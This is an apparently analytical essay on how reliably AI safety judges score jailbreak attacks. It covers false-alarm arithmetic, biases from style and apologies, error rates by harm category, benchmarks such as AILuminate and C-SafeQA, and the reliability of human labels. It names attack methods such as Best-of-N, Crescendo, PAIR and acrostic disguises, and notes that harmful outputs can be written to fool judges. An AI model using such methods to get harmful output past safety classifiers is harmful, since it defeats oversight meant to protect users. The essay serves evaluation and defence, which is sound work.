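Changing the judges' cutoffs would not have solved the problem. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a cutoff, and random guessing would give 0.5. For JailJudge, another judge in the study, the AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks.

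These scores are poor partly because of how the researchers chose responses for labelling. People labelled only responses that one judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongReject, had already flagged. Most attack attempts fail, and the researchers wanted to keep annotators from spending their time on thousands of plain refusals. But plain refusals are the easiest safe responses to judge, and the labelled set contains few of them.

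This filtering can have a large effect on scores. StrongReject would be right on exactly 50% of the balanced set, however good it was, because it had flagged every response in the set. Other judges lose more accuracy the more of StrongReject's mistakes they share. For example, a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate on all responses has a balanced accuracy of 90%. If it flags half of the safe responses that StrongReject wrongly flagged, its balanced accuracy on the filtered set would fall to about 70%.

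"Near chance" therefore describes how well the judges separate harmful from harmless responses among those StrongReject flagged. The judges' accuracy on all responses could be much higher. The data also can't show StrongReject's recall, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag. For the other judges, the data show recall only on the harmful responses that StrongReject flagged.

The result still matters for evaluators who want to check flags without human help, because a second judge would remove few of the first judge's errors if both tend to make the same ones. The researchers found harmful requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

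### How many of the flags were correct?

The March 2026 text of the paper describes the 6,642 labelled responses as "harmful (1437, 78%) and harmless (5205, 22%)". The percentages don't match the counts, because 1,437 is 22% of the total.

The researchers write that the number of responses decreases from level 1 to level 5. If so, levels 1 and 2, which count as harmless, must contain at least two-fifths of the responses, so the harmful share can't be 78%. The counts are therefore correct, and the percentages are swapped. About 22% of the labelled responses were harmful, and that share is StrongReject's precision on this sample.

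The filtering does not bias precision the way it biases accuracy, because precision depends only on flagged responses. The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by precision, and many of them fall sharply. This correction does not account for successful attacks that the judge missed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

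Precision falls when most responses are safe, so low precision on responses to Best-of-N does not prove that the judge has a higher false-alarm rate on them. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how many safe responses the judge passed. There is separate evidence that some attacks increase the false-alarm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work showing that common judges mistake certain made-up or confused responses for successful attacks, and suggest that some attack methods produce more of these responses than others.

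### False flags over repeated attempts

Evaluators can count attack success by response or by prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human labels for single responses but calculates the attack success rate by prompt. A prompt counts as a success if the judge flags any response to it, so each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

If the target model never gives an unsafe response, and false alarms occur independently at a rate *f*, the chance of at least one false flag in *k* attempts is:

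1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| False-alarm rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would report a successful attack on 63% of prompts after 100 attempts each, even if the model responded safely every time. To keep that figure below 5% with 10,000 attempts per prompt, the judge could wrongly flag only about one safe response in 200,000.

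These calculations overstate the problem if false alarms cluster on certain prompts. They probably do, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. If all the false alarms came from a tenth of the prompts, an average false-alarm rate of 1% would produce false successes on about 10% of prompts after 100 attempts on each, instead of 63%.

Real successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They took the number 392 from a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The two rates measured different things, because the researchers sampled 392 responses per prompt for the first method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but sampled only one response per prompt for the second.

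They also tested how much repetition achieves without an attack. They sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with settings that made its responses highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is approximate because the judges differed, but an evaluator who tests a new attack should compare it with the same number of attempts using plain prompts.

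Corrections also depend on whether results are counted per prompt or per response. Multiplying a success rate for prompts by the precision for responses is reasonable if the evaluator stops at the first flag for each prompt. If a prompt has many flagged responses, this lowers the success rate too much, because only one of them has to be unsafe for the prompt to count as a success. At a precision of 22%, a single flag has a 22% chance of being correct, but the chance that at least one of ten flags is correct would be about 92% if their errors were independent.

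*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each prompt instead of stopping at the first. People can then read them until they find one that is truly unsafe. If they find none, the prompt should not count as a success.

### Errors caused by writing style

Two models can convey the same harmful content in different styles, and a judge may catch one and miss the other. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) restyled the outputs in a labelled dataset and measured how this changed the errors of four widely used open judge models, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. Changing only the style raised the miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points.

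Suppose a judge has 90% recall on a model whose outputs are unsafe 10% of the time. The judge would correctly flag 9% of all outputs. If a new version of the model wrote in a style that lowered recall by 24 points, the judge would correctly flag only 6.6%. The developer could report that unsafe outputs had fallen by more than a quarter when only the style had changed.

Response length may have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence from HarmBench that attack success rates fall as target models write longer responses, and they consider judge errors a plausible cause.

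Judge models also differ in how apologies affect their verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges to choose the safer of two responses, using 576 prompts on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one included an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time. Command R tended to prefer the version without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

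The effect was smaller but still substantial when the responses came from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the judges. Changing the order of the two responses shifted win rates by up to 29 points. An evaluator can cancel out much of the order effect by judging each pair in both orders, but apologies have no equally simple remedy because they are part of what the model wrote.

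These judges compared pairs of outputs, so the results do not directly give recall or false-alarm rates for a judge that labels single outputs. The judges are also models from 2023 and 2024. The more lasting lesson for validation is Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's finding that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily less affected by superficial features. If most of the safe responses in a calibration set contain an apology, a judge that merely looks for apologies will score well on it. That judge will misjudge a model that apologises but complies, or one that refuses without apologising.

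Combining several judges' verdicts reduced the influence of apologies and similar features but did not remove it. People can also write outputs to mislead a judge, and Eiras and colleagues found that some judges could be made to classify every harmful output as safe.

### Measuring errors separately for each model

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method. This takes more labels than a single overall check. An evaluator would need about 200 safe outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 8%. With 50 from each, the evaluator would expect one false alarm for one model and four for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

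A study with four models and five attacks, like *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would need about 4,000 safe outputs to test every combination this way. Evaluators with fewer labels can concentrate on the comparisons that support their main conclusions. Small gaps need the most checking because, when unsafe outputs are rare, a gap of six points in flag rates could come entirely from a gap of about six points in false-alarm rates. A difference in false-alarm rates is less likely to explain a gap of 40 points, although the Mistral result shows that it can.

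Reviewers who just want to compare unsafe rates don't need the false-alarm rates if they label each model's flagged and unflagged outputs separately. In the example at the start of this section, the judge flagged 6.4% of one model's outputs and 12.1% of the other's. Reviewers who read 100 flagged outputs from each model would find about 70 unsafe ones from the first and 37 from the second. Multiplying each model's flag rate by the judge's precision on that model gives 4.5% for both, with margins of about 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points, so the apparent difference disappears after 200 labels. Labels on the unflagged outputs would help to show whether the judge missed more unsafe outputs from one model than from the other.

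## When should errors be reported for each harm category, and how?

A judge's error rates can differ between harm categories. Evaluators should therefore report errors by category if they publish unsafe rates by category, or if an overall figure includes a small but serious category.

Suppose a judge raises 400 flags for violence, of which 95% are correct, and 20 flags for self-harm, of which 30% are correct. Overall precision is 92%, because 386 of the 420 flags are correct. A reader who applied that figure to self-harm would expect about 18 real cases among the 20 flags, but there are only six. Overall precision also depends on the share of flags in each category. If the next evaluation produced 200 flags in each category, and precision within each category stayed the same, overall precision would fall to 62.5%.

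### Seven judges on the same responses

C-SafeQA, the Chinese benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contains 37,660 responses, of which 35,508 answer prompts disguised in one of 21 ways and the rest answer plain prompts. The researchers compared seven trained safety classifiers' verdicts on the responses to disguised prompts with reference labels. Excluding those with a disputed reference label, 20.1% of the responses to disguised prompts were unsafe.

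They publish recall, false-alarm rates and precision. Together with the unsafe rate, these determine the flag rates in the last column.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% | 15% |
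| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% | 24% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% | 64% |

The published unsafe rate for these responses could have been 7% with the most precise judge, 23% with YuFeng-XGuard, which has the best F1 score, or 64% with PolyGuard. YuFeng-XGuard's figure is close to the true rate only because its errors nearly cancel out. It missed 36% of the unsafe responses, and 44% of its flags were wrong. If it missed unsafe responses and flagged safe ones at the same rates in a harm category where 5% of responses were unsafe, it would flag 15% of responses, three times the true figure.

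### Why the conflict rate is hard to interpret

Yang and colleagues compared harm categories by "conflict rate", the share of responses on which the judge's verdict differs from the reference label. They calculated it for each of the seven judges in each of seven categories, and it was higher on disguised prompts than on plain ones in 45 of the 49 combinations.

This does not necessarily mean that the judges made errors at higher rates. The conflict rate combines misses and false alarms in proportions that depend on the unsafe rate *u*:

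conflict rate = miss rate × *u* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *u*)

Of the 2,152 responses to plain prompts, 39 (1.8%) were unsafe, compared with 20.1% of responses to disguised prompts. Every judge except PolyGuard has a miss rate well above its false-alarm rate, so its conflict rate rises when unsafe responses become more common. With the error rates in the table, WildGuard's conflict rate would rise from 4.5% to 18% as the unsafe rate rose from 1.8% to 20.1%, while PolyGuard's would fall slightly, from 69% to 66%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference in unsafe rates explains why PolyGuard's conflict rate fell in some categories, but it also accounts for much of the rise elsewhere.

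At least one judge, YuFeng-XGuard, does seem to have become less accurate on disguised prompts. On plain prompts, the conflict rate was below 8% in 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. PolyGuard accounts for seven of the other nine, so YuFeng-XGuard must have been below 8% in at least five of the seven categories. Few responses to plain prompts were unsafe, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been much above 8%, compared with 12.4% on disguised prompts.

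The plain prompts also provide the clearest evidence that errors differ by category. PolyGuard's conflict rate was 32.1% for unethical content and 94.6% for violence and terrorism. Nearly all of these conflicts must be false alarms, so PolyGuard wrongly flagged about a third of the safe responses in the first category and almost all in the second.

The evidence is weaker for the other six judges. Their conflict rates on disguised prompts ranged from 14.2% to 23.6% across categories. But the categories' unsafe rates also varied, from 18.3% to 23.6%, and that variation alone would change WildGuard's conflict rate by about four points.

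The type of disguise made a larger difference. Two of the 21 methods hide a message in the first characters of successive lines, and no judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses to one or 27% of those to the other. PolyGuard wrongly flagged at least 98.7% of the safe responses to three role-play methods. C-SafeQA applies the same disguises in every category, so these effects don't distort its comparison of categories. But if an evaluation used role-play mostly for violence and encoding mostly for fraud, differences caused by the disguise could be mistaken for differences between the categories.

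Yang and colleagues propose that every report on a judge should include at least:

- recall, precision and the false-alarm rate on responses to risky prompts
- how the evaluator counted "disputed" verdicts, a choice that moves Qwen3Guard's flag rate from 15% to 24%
- the share of the judge's outputs that could be converted into a verdict, since NeMo Guard gave 625 that could not
- the conflict rate for each category and each type of disguise.

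The last item would be more useful as separate recall and false-alarm rates. The researchers have released the reference label, category, disguise and all seven verdicts for every disguised prompt, so readers can calculate both rates.

### Agreement about violence and about financial advice

The definition of "unsafe" can be clear in one harm category and vague in another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). They had GPT-4o-mini answer 56 requests about violence and other overt harms, and 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as estimating a credit score. Six language models then judged each answer on six yes-or-no questions.

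The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges. The table shows the results for two of the questions on the English answers.

| Question | Subject | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | Violence | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is the answer safe? | Regulated advice | 73.8% | −0.04 |
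| Is the answer a refusal? | Violence | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the answer a refusal? | Regulated advice | 99.8% | 0.40 |

The judges' raw agreement on refusals was higher for regulated advice than for violence, but alpha was less than half as high. GPT-4o-mini almost never refused to give advice, so the judges could agree by always answering "no". The same problem affects measures of a single judge's consistency. GPT-4o-mini, also one of the judges, gave the same safety verdict on every advice answer in all six languages tested. This 100% agreement doesn't show whether it could recognise an unsafe answer.

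The judges agreed on the safety of advice no more than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most of the other judges accepted them. Raw agreement can be fairly high even when it is no better than chance. For example, if five judges called every answer safe and the sixth called every answer unsafe, the average pair of judges would still agree 67% of the time.

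The study has no human reference labels, so it can't show which judges were right or how often they missed unsafe answers. The violence answers were also easy to judge because most were refusals or standard disclaimers. Still, Haiku's verdicts show that some of the disagreement about advice was over the policy itself. For a category like this, evaluators have to decide what counts as unsafe before they can measure a judge's errors.

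### Which category does an output belong to?

An output can have up to three categories, one each from the prompt, the judge and the reference label. The right one depends on the error measure.

| Measure | Group outputs by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The judge's category | The judge can assign a category to every output it flags |
| Recall | The reference category | The judge assigns no harm category to an output it misses |
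| False-alarm rate | The prompt's category | A safe response contains no harm to categorise |

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count a flag as correct when the output is unsafe but belongs to a different category. Suppose a judge flags 100 outputs as hate speech, of which 70 are hate speech, 20 are threats or harassment, and 10 are safe. Its precision is 90% for unsafe outputs and 70% for hate speech. The 90% figure matters to a company that blocks all unsafe outputs in the same way, but an evaluator who publishes a rate for hate speech needs the 70% figure.

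If the judge outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", the evaluator can group the results by the prompt's category. Each category then has a full table of the four counts, which is enough to correct its flag rate. For violence, for example, the corrected figure is the rate of unsafe responses to prompts about violence, which may differ from the rate of violent responses.

### How AILuminate reports errors by hazard

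MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, faces these problems in AILuminate, which gives each target model an overall safety grade and a grade for each of 12 hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) explains that v1.0, the original safety benchmark, uses a panel of judges and assigns each response to the hazard of its prompt, but acknowledges that this assignment can be wrong. For example, a prompt about defamation can draw a response that contains no defamation but helps with a non-violent crime. A response that endorses violence against an ethnic group belongs under both hate and violent crime, but counts only under the hazard of its prompt.

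MLCommons tuned the panel to miss as few unsafe responses as possible and accepted a high false-alarm rate. The grades compare a model's flag rate with that of a reference system. A model gets "Good" if its flag rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, and "Fair" if it is at least 1.5 but less than 3 times as high. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the false alarms affect the grades much less because they also raise the reference system's flag rate.

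However, false alarms don't cancel out in a ratio. Suppose that, for one hazard, 2% of a model's responses and 1% of the reference system's are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from each. The model gives unsafe responses twice as often as the reference and should be graded "Fair". If the judge also wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses, it would flag 11.6% of the model's responses and 10.8% of the reference's, a ratio of 1.07, and the model would be graded "Good". If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of safe responses, the ratio would be about 1.6 and the grade "Fair". A model could therefore get different grades for two hazards just because the judge raises more false alarms on one of them.

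The top grade, "Excellent", requires a flag rate of 0.1% or less. The official test has 12,000 prompts, or about 1,000 per hazard if evenly divided, so a perfectly safe model would miss this grade for a hazard after two false alarms.

MLCommons later built a benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For version 0.5, described in *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) replaced the panel with a single language model and a grading prompt. They tested this judge on 921 labelled items covering all 12 hazards, which they altered using every attack technique in the benchmark. The judge missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. MLCommons says in its questions and answers about this version that these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

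Goel and colleagues report target models' results for each hazard but give only one pair of error rates for all the hazards combined. They mention checking the judge's errors by hazard as possible future work. The table shows average flag rates for 39 target models, calculated from the published shares of safe responses.

| Hazard | Flag rate without attacks | Flag rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
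| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% |
| Intellectual property | 11.9% | 34.1% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 41.3% |
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 47.1% |
| All 12 hazards | 20.1% | 39.9% |

The pooled false-alarm rate can't apply to the tests without attacks. If the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses in every hazard, no hazard could have a flag rate below 29.7%, but 11 of the 12 hazards do. Correcting the flag rate for hate with the pooled error rates would give a negative unsafe rate.

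The pooled rates could apply under attack, where they imply an overall unsafe rate of about 19%. But the differences between hazards might come entirely from differences in the judge's false-alarm rate. If every hazard had an unsafe rate of 19%, false-alarm rates of 23% for intellectual property and 39% for sexual content would produce their flag rates of 34.1% and 47.1%. The labelled set could not reliably rule out this explanation because it averages only 77 items per hazard. Even if 60 were safe, the margin of error on each hazard's false-alarm rate would be about 12 points.

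In version 0.7 of the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons (2026) warns that aggregate measures can hide a judge's systematic blind spots and recommends examining the judge's performance on each family of attacks. The results from C-SafeQA support this advice. Readers would also need the judge's error rates for each hazard to interpret the hazard grades.

### Small categories and chance differences

Reporting errors by category leaves fewer outputs for estimating each rate. A judge that misses none of 40 unsafe outputs in a category has a measured recall of 100%, but the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is still about 7%. To lower that bound to 2%, the evaluator would need about 150 unsafe outputs without a miss, or 1,800 for 12 categories. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample would need about 90,000 outputs to include 1,800 unsafe ones. Evaluators can find unsafe outputs faster by using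 attacks or less safe models, but the judge may make different errors on outputs obtained that way.

Small categories also tend to have extreme measured rates by chance. Suppose a judge has a false-alarm rate of exactly 10% in each of 12 categories, and the evaluator checks 40 safe outputs in each. On average, the highest of the 12 measured rates would be about 18% and the lowest about 3%. If a report singled out the "worst" category, the difference it described would be due only to chance.

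Significance tests don't solve this problem unless they account for the number of comparisons. If an evaluator runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no category really differs, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Testing 49 combinations of judge and category, as in C-SafeQA, at the 5% level would give a 92% chance of at least one false finding if the tests were independent and no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each would have to be significant at the 0.4% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding to at most 5%. The stricter level also makes real differences harder to detect. An evaluator can miss fewer of them by choosing in advance the two or three categories that matter most and testing only those.

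Large differences in precision can be clear even when a category has few flags. In the example at the start of this section, six of 20 self-harm flags were correct. The 95% confidence interval for that precision runs from about 12% to 54%, well below the 95% precision for violence. The evaluator can't give an exact precision for the self-harm flags but can still warn readers not to rely on them without human review.

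### Averaging across categories

Two common ways to combine category results are micro and macro averages. A micro average pools all the outputs, so larger categories have more influence. A macro average gives each category's rate the same weight. In the violence and self-harm example, the micro average of precision is 92% and the macro average is 62.5%.

The micro average is the share of this evaluation's flags that were correct. The macro average better describes how well a judge handles a typical category, but it is less certain because small categories count as much as large ones. In the example, its margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 2 for the micro average. The two averages are the same when every category has the same number of relevant outputs, which is why AILuminate's overall safe rates match the simple averages of its 12 hazard rates.

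Neither average accounts for how serious the harm is. In C-SafeQA, the illegal activities category had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven under disguised prompts, at 18.3%, but the highest share of responses that gave practical help with something harmful, at 13.3%. An evaluator who cares most about such help could give that category more weight, but should publish the weights and the per-category results so that readers can apply their own weights.

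### Dividing human labels among categories

The choice of average affects how evaluators should divide their human labels among categories. Suppose a judge has flagged a very large number of outputs, with 82% of the flags in one category and 2% in each of nine others. In every category, 10% of the flags are wrong. The evaluator can collect 1,000 labels to estimate the share of wrong flags.

| Method | Labels for the large category | Labels for each small category | Overall margin | Margin for each small category |
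|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 820 | 20 | ±1.9 points | ±13 points |
| At least 50 per category | 550 | 50 | ±2.1 points | ±8 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | ±4.8 points | ±6 points |

Proportional allocation gives the most precise overall figure but imprecise estimates for the small categories. Equal allocation is better for comparing categories, but it makes the overall figure much less certain, and the evaluator has to weight each category by its share of the flags to calculate it. Setting a minimum for every category and giving the rest to the largest is often a good compromise. In this example, it reduces the margin for the small categories from 13 points to 8 and adds only 0.2 points to the overall margin.

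These calculations work for flagged outputs because the judge has already sorted them by category. For recall, evaluators don't know each output's reference category before labelling, so they can sample by the prompt's category and keep labelling until each reference category has enough unsafe outputs.

### Merging categories or sharing information between them

An evaluator with too few labels can merge related categories. This is best done before looking at the results, since otherwise the evaluator could merge a bad category into a good one. Similar names are not enough to justify merging. For example, AILuminate treats sex-related crimes and sexual content as separate hazards. In the jailbreak benchmark's tests without attacks, the judge flagged 18.1% of responses for sex-related crimes and 40.7% for sexual content, a difference that a combined rate of about 29% would have hidden.

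Partial pooling keeps the categories separate but moves each category's rate towards the overall rate. The smaller the category, the further it moves. In a simple version, the adjusted rate is:

adjusted rate = (errors + *k* × overall rate) ÷ (outputs + *k*)

The number *k* sets how strongly the overall rate influences each category's adjusted rate. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is 10% and *k* is 40. A category with 5 false alarms among 20 safe outputs has a measured rate of 25% and an adjusted rate of 15%. A category with 100 false alarms among 400 safe outputs has the same measured rate but an adjusted rate of 23.6%, because 400 outputs are stronger evidence that the category's true rate differs from the overall rate.

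Evaluators normally estimate the strength of this adjustment from the data. If categories differ little beyond what chance would produce, the statistical model moves their rates closer together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this approach in a framework for assessing judges. Its models predict each score from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a human or a language model, and of the response, such as its length or which model wrote it. They also give an uncertainty range for each estimate.

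An evaluator could add harm category to such a model as a group. Fitting the model to outputs that humans labelled safe would give each category's false-alarm rate, and fitting it to outputs they labelled unsafe would give each category's recall. Including response length could show whether a category has more false alarms only because its responses are longer. The software for the models in *Skewed Score* is freely available as the HiBayes package.

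The paper demonstrates the method only on simulated data, which doesn't show how similar a judge's errors are across real harm categories. If one small category truly differs from the rest, partial pooling can hide the difference. With an overall precision of 92% and a *k* of 40, the self-harm category, with six correct flags out of 20 (30%), would get an adjusted precision of 71%. A model that accounted for how much the categories differ would use a smaller *k*, and a *k* of 2 would give an adjusted precision of 36%. Data from only a few categories can't reliably determine the right *k*, so evaluators should publish the original counts next to any adjusted rates.

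### When to print counts without a rate

Some categories have too few outputs for a percentage to be useful. With fewer than about 20 outputs, a single error changes the rate by more than five percentage points, so a count such as "one miss in six unsafe outputs" is better than "a miss rate of 16.7%", which suggests far more precision than the data have. From 20 to about 100 outputs, a rate is reasonable if the counts and a confidence interval appear next to it. If a category has no unsafe outputs, the report should mark recall as undefined instead of printing 0% or 100%.

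The cutoff applies to the denominator of each measure, so one category may need a rate for false alarms but only counts for misses. For example, C-SafeQA's plain prompts drew 2,113 safe responses, an average of about 300 per category, which is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate to within a few percentage points. They drew only 39 unsafe responses, an average of fewer than six per category, so a report could give only the number each judge caught.

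## How trustworthy are the human labels the judge is scored against?

The calculations so far have mostly treated the human labels as correct. Annotators make mistakes too, and when unsafe outputs are rare, even a low error rate among annotators can make a good judge look poor.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) are unsafe. The annotators label all 200 correctly, but they also mislabel 2% of the 9,800 safe outputs (196) as unsafe. About half of the 396 "unsafe" labels are wrong. A perfect judge would flag only the 200 truly unsafe outputs, so its measured recall would be 200/396, or 51%.

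| True unsafe rate | Truly unsafe outputs | Safe outputs labelled unsafe | Measured recall of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 20% |

The opposite mistake, labeling unsafe outputs as safe, lowers measured precision less. If the annotators overlooked 2% of the 200 unsafe outputs, only four labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would have a measured precision of 98%.

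The effect of label errors also depends on whether the judge makes the same ones. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* distinguishes label errors that are independent of the classifier's errors from those that tend to coincide with them. Independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while shared errors can make it look better. A judge that repeated all 196 of the annotators' mistakes would appear perfect, although half of its flags would be wrong.

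The corrections described earlier do not help, because they treat the annotators' labels as correct and so move the flag rate towards the rate the annotators would report. In the 2% example, that rate is about 4%, twice the true one. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests, describes methods that correct a test's measured error rates for mistakes in the reference. Evaluators can use these methods only if they know the reference's error rates.

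### When two humans disagree about compliance

Two careful annotators can disagree about the same response because they draw the line in different places. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured such disagreement for a platform that tests models with text, images, audio and video. Their judge, GPT-5.2, sorts responses into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, two kinds of refusal, and no usable response. The researchers labelled responses themselves and calculated Cohen's kappa for two possible boundaries.

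| Boundary | Two humans (50 responses) | Judge and human (140 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance versus everything else | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Full or partial compliance versus everything else | 0.69 | 0.57 |

For full compliance, the judge had a recall of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.58. It put 50 of the 140 responses in that category, which matched the human labels for 29 of those 50.

The figures for full compliance do not show that the judge is better than a human, because they come from different samples and, with 50 responses, the 95% interval for the human figure is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Wang and colleagues therefore don't treat either figure as higher. A reasonable reading is that the judge disagrees with a human about as much as a second human would.

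A perfect judge should agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other. It would disagree with an annotator only when that annotator was wrong, whereas two annotators disagree when either one makes an error that the other does not. If half of the outputs were unsafe and each annotator independently mislabelled one in eight, the two annotators would have a kappa of 0.56 with each other, but a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.75 with either of them. A judge that only matches the agreement between annotators probably makes about as many errors as one annotator, and it could make more if it shares their mistakes.

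Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements. The judge in *MUSE* labelled 50 responses as full compliance and the humans labelled 31, so their compliance rates would differ. Wang and colleagues had oversampled the judge's compliance verdicts, but their reweighted figures still imply about three false alarms for every miss.

Low human agreement also makes the precision of 0.58 hard to interpret. The judge may have applied the full-compliance label too readily to the 21 responses counted as false positives, or a second annotator might have agreed with the judge on some of them. Telling these explanations apart would require clearer labeling rules or more labels on those responses.

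Wang and colleagues address the disputed boundary between full and partial compliance by publishing two attack success rates, one that counts only full compliance and one that also counts partial compliance. The gap between the two rates shows how much the result depends on that boundary. Under Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 13% and 49%. Under PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 93% and 98%, so counting partial compliance makes little difference there.

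Humans agree with each other better under the broader definition, but the judge still makes errors. The published precision, recall and kappa imply that humans agreed with the judge on only 74 of the 100 responses it called fully or partially compliant. Given the higher human agreement, ambiguity in the policy is a less convincing explanation for the other 26.

Agreement in other papers varies with the task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.54 between two humans and 0.52 between judge and human on one set of labels. The paper suggests that fine distinctions in the coding scheme cause much of the difficulty. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where humans and the judge checked responses for specific violations, reports 0.76 between humans and 0.71 between judge and human. That comparison is cleaner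 because two people and the judge all labelled the same 90 responses.

### Training an annotator on the rubric

A judge's agreement with human labels can rise because the annotator has learned the rules better. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared a GPT-4o-mini judge with a human annotator on responses to AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. The two agreed on 74.1% of responses in an earlier study (kappa 0.484) and on 80.0% of 200 responses in a second study (kappa 0.598), after the annotator had trained on the benchmark's rubric.

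Part of the rise comes from a change in how the researchers counted gibberish. Under the earlier rule, agreement in the second study was 79.0%, so the comparable gain is about five percentage points. The margin of error on 200 responses is more than five points, so chance could explain the gain.

Training the annotator on the rubric is legitimate because the labels are supposed to follow it, but training on the judge's past verdicts could teach the annotator to copy the judge. Here the annotator, one of the two authors, could not see the judge's labels.

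With only one annotator, nobody can tell how many of the remaining 40 disagreements were the judge's errors. The confidence ratings don't help either, because the annotator marked 199 of the 200 labels "high confidence". Agreement was lower on the rubric's full three-level scale, at 49.0%, mainly because the judge's "non-refusal" label did not correspond to the rubric's middle score. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore use the judge only for two-way verdicts.

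### Re-examining only the disagreements

Evaluators often recheck cases where the judge and human disagree, and correct the human label if the judge turns out to be right. This can fix mistakes, but it makes the resulting agreement figure misleading because it can remove disagreements without revealing cases where the judge and human made the same mistake.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used this procedure in *Refusing the Impossible*, a study of coding models. They asked the models for programs that cannot be written as requested, for example because a software package does not exist, and a judge classified each response as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. One author labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. The judge agreed with the resulting labels on 130 responses (94%), with a kappa of 0.91.

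The blind first pass is a strength because the judge could not influence the initial labels. However, the 94% is the agreement rate after the second look, and the paper does not give the rate before it. Nobody re-examined the responses on which the judge and author agreed. If both had made the same mistake on 5% of those 130 responses, the judge's true accuracy would be about 89%.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against using it to estimate a test's accuracy. In the agency's example, 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one, and the two tests agree on 211 people (95.9%). A reliable third test then settles the nine disagreements, eight in favour of the new test, and apparent agreement rises to 99.5%.

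But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed. The new test's true recall is 86.3%, while recall calculated from the revised table would be 97.8%. The FDA notes that even settling disagreements by flipping a coin would improve apparent agreement.

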